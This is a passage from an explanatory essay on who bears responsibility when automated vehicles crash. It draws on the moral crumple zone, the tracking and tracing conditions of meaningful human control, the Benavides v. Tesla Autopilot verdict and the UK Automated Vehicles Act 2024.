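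Regulators, as well as carmakers, define the driver's role. UNECE permits Level 2 systems while warning that drivers supervise less as the systems improve, so regulators arguably share the responsibility.

The argument is strongest for supervision. In a takeover, most people can usually do what is asked of a Level 3 driver if they have ten seconds to respond and the car stops itself when they don't. A remote worker can approve a manoeuvre competently given clear images and enough time, and if the images are poor, it makes more sense to blame the company that supplied them. Under optional intervention, a passenger who never presses the stop button has not failed in any duty.

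### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the person closest to an accident often gets most of the blame. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which examines several well-known accidents in automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system's reputation. Companies may create one deliberately or by accident.

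Memex, the blog of the Observer columnist John Naughton, applies the idea to the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of an Air France jet and the Uber operator in Tempe.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had power. The light went off when the system ordered the valve to close, so the operators believed it had closed and reduced the emergency cooling. They made a serious mistake, but the panel had misled them about whether the valve was closed, which was what they most needed to know.

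In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France aircraft over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, a problem with automation that Bainbridge had described. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

The law can reinforce the pattern. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that American aviation rules hold pilots responsible for the aircraft even while software is flying it. Such a rule makes sense because it leaves no doubt about who must act in an emergency, but it doesn't establish who caused the failure.

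The term "moral crumple zone" can also be misused to excuse anyone who was working with a machine. Identifying a real case requires comparing the person's share of the blame with the control they actually had.

### The Tempe prosecution

After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the operator but never the company. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney in Arizona, who had taken over the case from another county, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of the victim's family soon after the crash. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

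An attentive operator would have had time to prevent the crash, so she had more control than the Three Mile Island operators did, and it would be wrong to call her a scapegoat.

But Uber's decisions about staffing and braking also contributed. The NTSB did not criticise the company's oversight of its operators until eight months after the prosecutor had cleared Uber. The operator deserved blame, but she was the only one to receive a criminal sentence.

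This is partly because a criminal court decides whether each defendant has been proved guilty of a particular crime beyond reasonable doubt. It can't assign 60 percent of the guilt to an operator and 40 percent to her employer. It is also harder to base a criminal charge on poor management by many people over many months than on a video playing on an operator's phone.

### Meaningful human control

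Philosophers have tried to specify what kind of control would make it fair to hold someone responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared a "responsibility gap" in which nobody could properly be held responsible for harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the concept into two conditions that designers can work towards.

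- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who understands the system and can answer for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls. A driverless taxi could meet both if it reliably slowed down for children and if somebody at the company understood its limits and took responsibility for them. A Level 2 car could fail both even though it has a driver.

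The cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise ignored some stationary vehicles at high speed to avoid false alarms. This design responded to one reason but not to a more important one, that a stopped car may have people in it. An attentive supervising driver can brake when the system does not. Tracking therefore depends on the car and driver together, and fails when the driver is not paying attention.

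The tracing condition is just as hard to satisfy. The manual did not specifically describe this limit, so the driver had a duty to intervene without knowing where the system was weakest. The engineers who did know were not in the car. To satisfy the condition, either the driver has to learn what the engineers know or someone at Ford has to take responsibility for what the driver doesn't know. The Volvo experiment suggests that describing the limit in the manual would not be enough.

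Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, examine the tracking condition in cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. They compare it with an older idea from traffic psychology, in which a driver has control by steering, choosing manoeuvres and picking a route. Tracking also requires the car's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, so a car can carry out every driver input and still not meet the condition.

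In the Austin school bus case, a remote worker gave a Waymo car a mistaken answer. The car acted on it and passed the bus, when it should have kept waiting for the children's safety.

The employees who worded the question and decided what each answer would do are better candidates for tracing the illegal pass than the worker who answered it, even though the worker made the visible mistake and would presumably be easy for Waymo to identify. Those employees understood far more of the system, while the worker saw a single question and may not have known that "No" would release the car. If the images clearly showed the stop arms, the worker also deserves blame for misreading them.

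German law assigns oversight of automated vehicles to a specific person, the technical supervisor, which makes responsibility easier to trace. But if companies expect supervisors to approve manoeuvres faster than they can assess them, the role could become a new moral crumple zone, in which supervisors are blamed for failures they had little control over.

The conditions don't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or how much a person must understand before it is fair to hold them to account. They are more useful for finding a gap in a design than for dividing damages after a crash.

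### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts have to divide damages. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

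McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides estate, who also sued Tesla. Such suits usually end in dismissal or settlement, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Beth Bloom threw out two of the claims before trial but let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. The plaintiffs alleged three design faults:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on a road that was unsuitable for it.
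- The car checked for hands on the wheel and did not monitor the driver with a camera.
- Automatic emergency braking did not react to obstacles outside the car's lane.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Carrier Management reports that the jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation is Tesla's third of a total of about $129 million. The punitive damages penalize Tesla's own conduct, so the jury's division of fault did not reduce them, and Tesla owes about $243 million in all.

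The misuse objection is unusually strong in this case. McGee was speeding, and Tesla says his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. Tesla also says that he had not read the warnings and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. In terms of tracking, the car responded to McGee's foot and not to his presumed wish to avoid hitting anyone. Tesla answers that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that no other car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

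This is a good reply to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the other two. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, or had warned him earlier to pay attention, McGee might not have felt free to search for his phone. But people also reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars, so nobody can be sure. We can't tell from the jury's 33 percent which of the alleged faults persuaded it, so the figure is a poor guide to how other juries would divide the blame.

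In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce support the company and warn that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the recklessness of the driver, McGee, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate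 $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The punitive damages seem more likely to be reduced or overturned than the finding of shared fault. In its post-trial motion, Tesla cited a 2025 ruling in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical. Tesla also argued that, if it was liable at all, total compensation should fall to $69 million and punitive damages should not exceed Tesla's share of that amount. If the Eleventh Circuit accepted both limits, Tesla would owe about $46 million, and the jury's finding that it was 33 percent at fault would stand.

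### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

British legislators tried to settle who is responsible before crashes happen. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must take general responsibility for keeping each authorised vehicle up to that standard.

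The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system drives. They wouldn't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, such as running a red light, but they keep a driver's other duties, such as arranging insurance. The Independent reports that the law reform bodies that proposed the scheme thought it "unrealistic to expect" an inattentive person to deal with events such as a burst tyre without a takeover request. Under SAE's stricter account of Level 3, the human should react to an evident malfunction even without an alert.

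The protection changes during a takeover. The table follows the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* through the stages.

| Situation | Is the person protected from prosecution for the driving? |
|---|---|
| The system is driving and has made no request | Yes |
| The car has made a request and the time allowed is still running | Yes, until the person takes control |
| The person has taken control, but an offence results from something the car did earlier | Yes, unless they also drove less well than a careful and competent driver |
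| The time has run out and the person has not taken over | No, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response |
| The person has tampered with the car so that the system works where it shouldn't | No |

In the moments after a takeover, responsibility under the Act depends on what caused the offence. A car might drift towards a barrier and hand over control half a second before hitting it. Under a simpler rule, the human would take the blame for being the driver at the moment of impact, which is a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

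Anyone relying on the protection must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time allowed had not run out. Much of the evidence will be in the car's data. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to that data among the main issues still to settle. Without access, an innocent user could struggle to show that the car never made a request.

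Driving that would be a crime if a human did it becomes a regulatory matter for the company, as McCormick (2022) explains in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*. Regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Prosecution remains possible in some cases, for example when a company gives false safety information and someone dies, according to the law firm Ashfords. Victims don't have to wait for regulators or courts, because an earlier law requires insurers to compensate them, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains.

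For vehicles with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey. In a British case like the one in Austin, regulators could therefore start with the company that organised the remote work, regardless of which employee sent the wrong answer.

None of this protects a Level 2 driver. A car that needs a human to monitor it fails the test for authorisation, so the person supervising it is still legally the driver. In the stalled lorry scenario, a Level 2 driver who realised too late that the car wasn't braking could face prosecution, whereas a user-in-charge whose car made no request would commit no driving offence. The argument about ability is strongest for supervision, yet British law leaves that duty entirely with the driver. There is a case for keeping drivers liable, since those who expected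 immunity would have even less reason to watch. But that does not justify relieving the carmaker of responsibility, and the Act's system of company responsibility doesn't extend to Level 2.

The Act does restrict how companies advertise these cars. From 7 January 2027 they may not use terms such as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" to promote an unauthorised vehicle, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). The maximum penalty is two years in prison. "Autopilot" is not on the list in the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

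The rest of the scheme is not yet working. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. In October 2026 the Department for Transport still had to analyse responses to its draft, and it expected to consult on the remaining rules around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. It aims to fully implement the scheme in 2027 (Mondaq, *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*). Until the first authorisation takes effect, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge.
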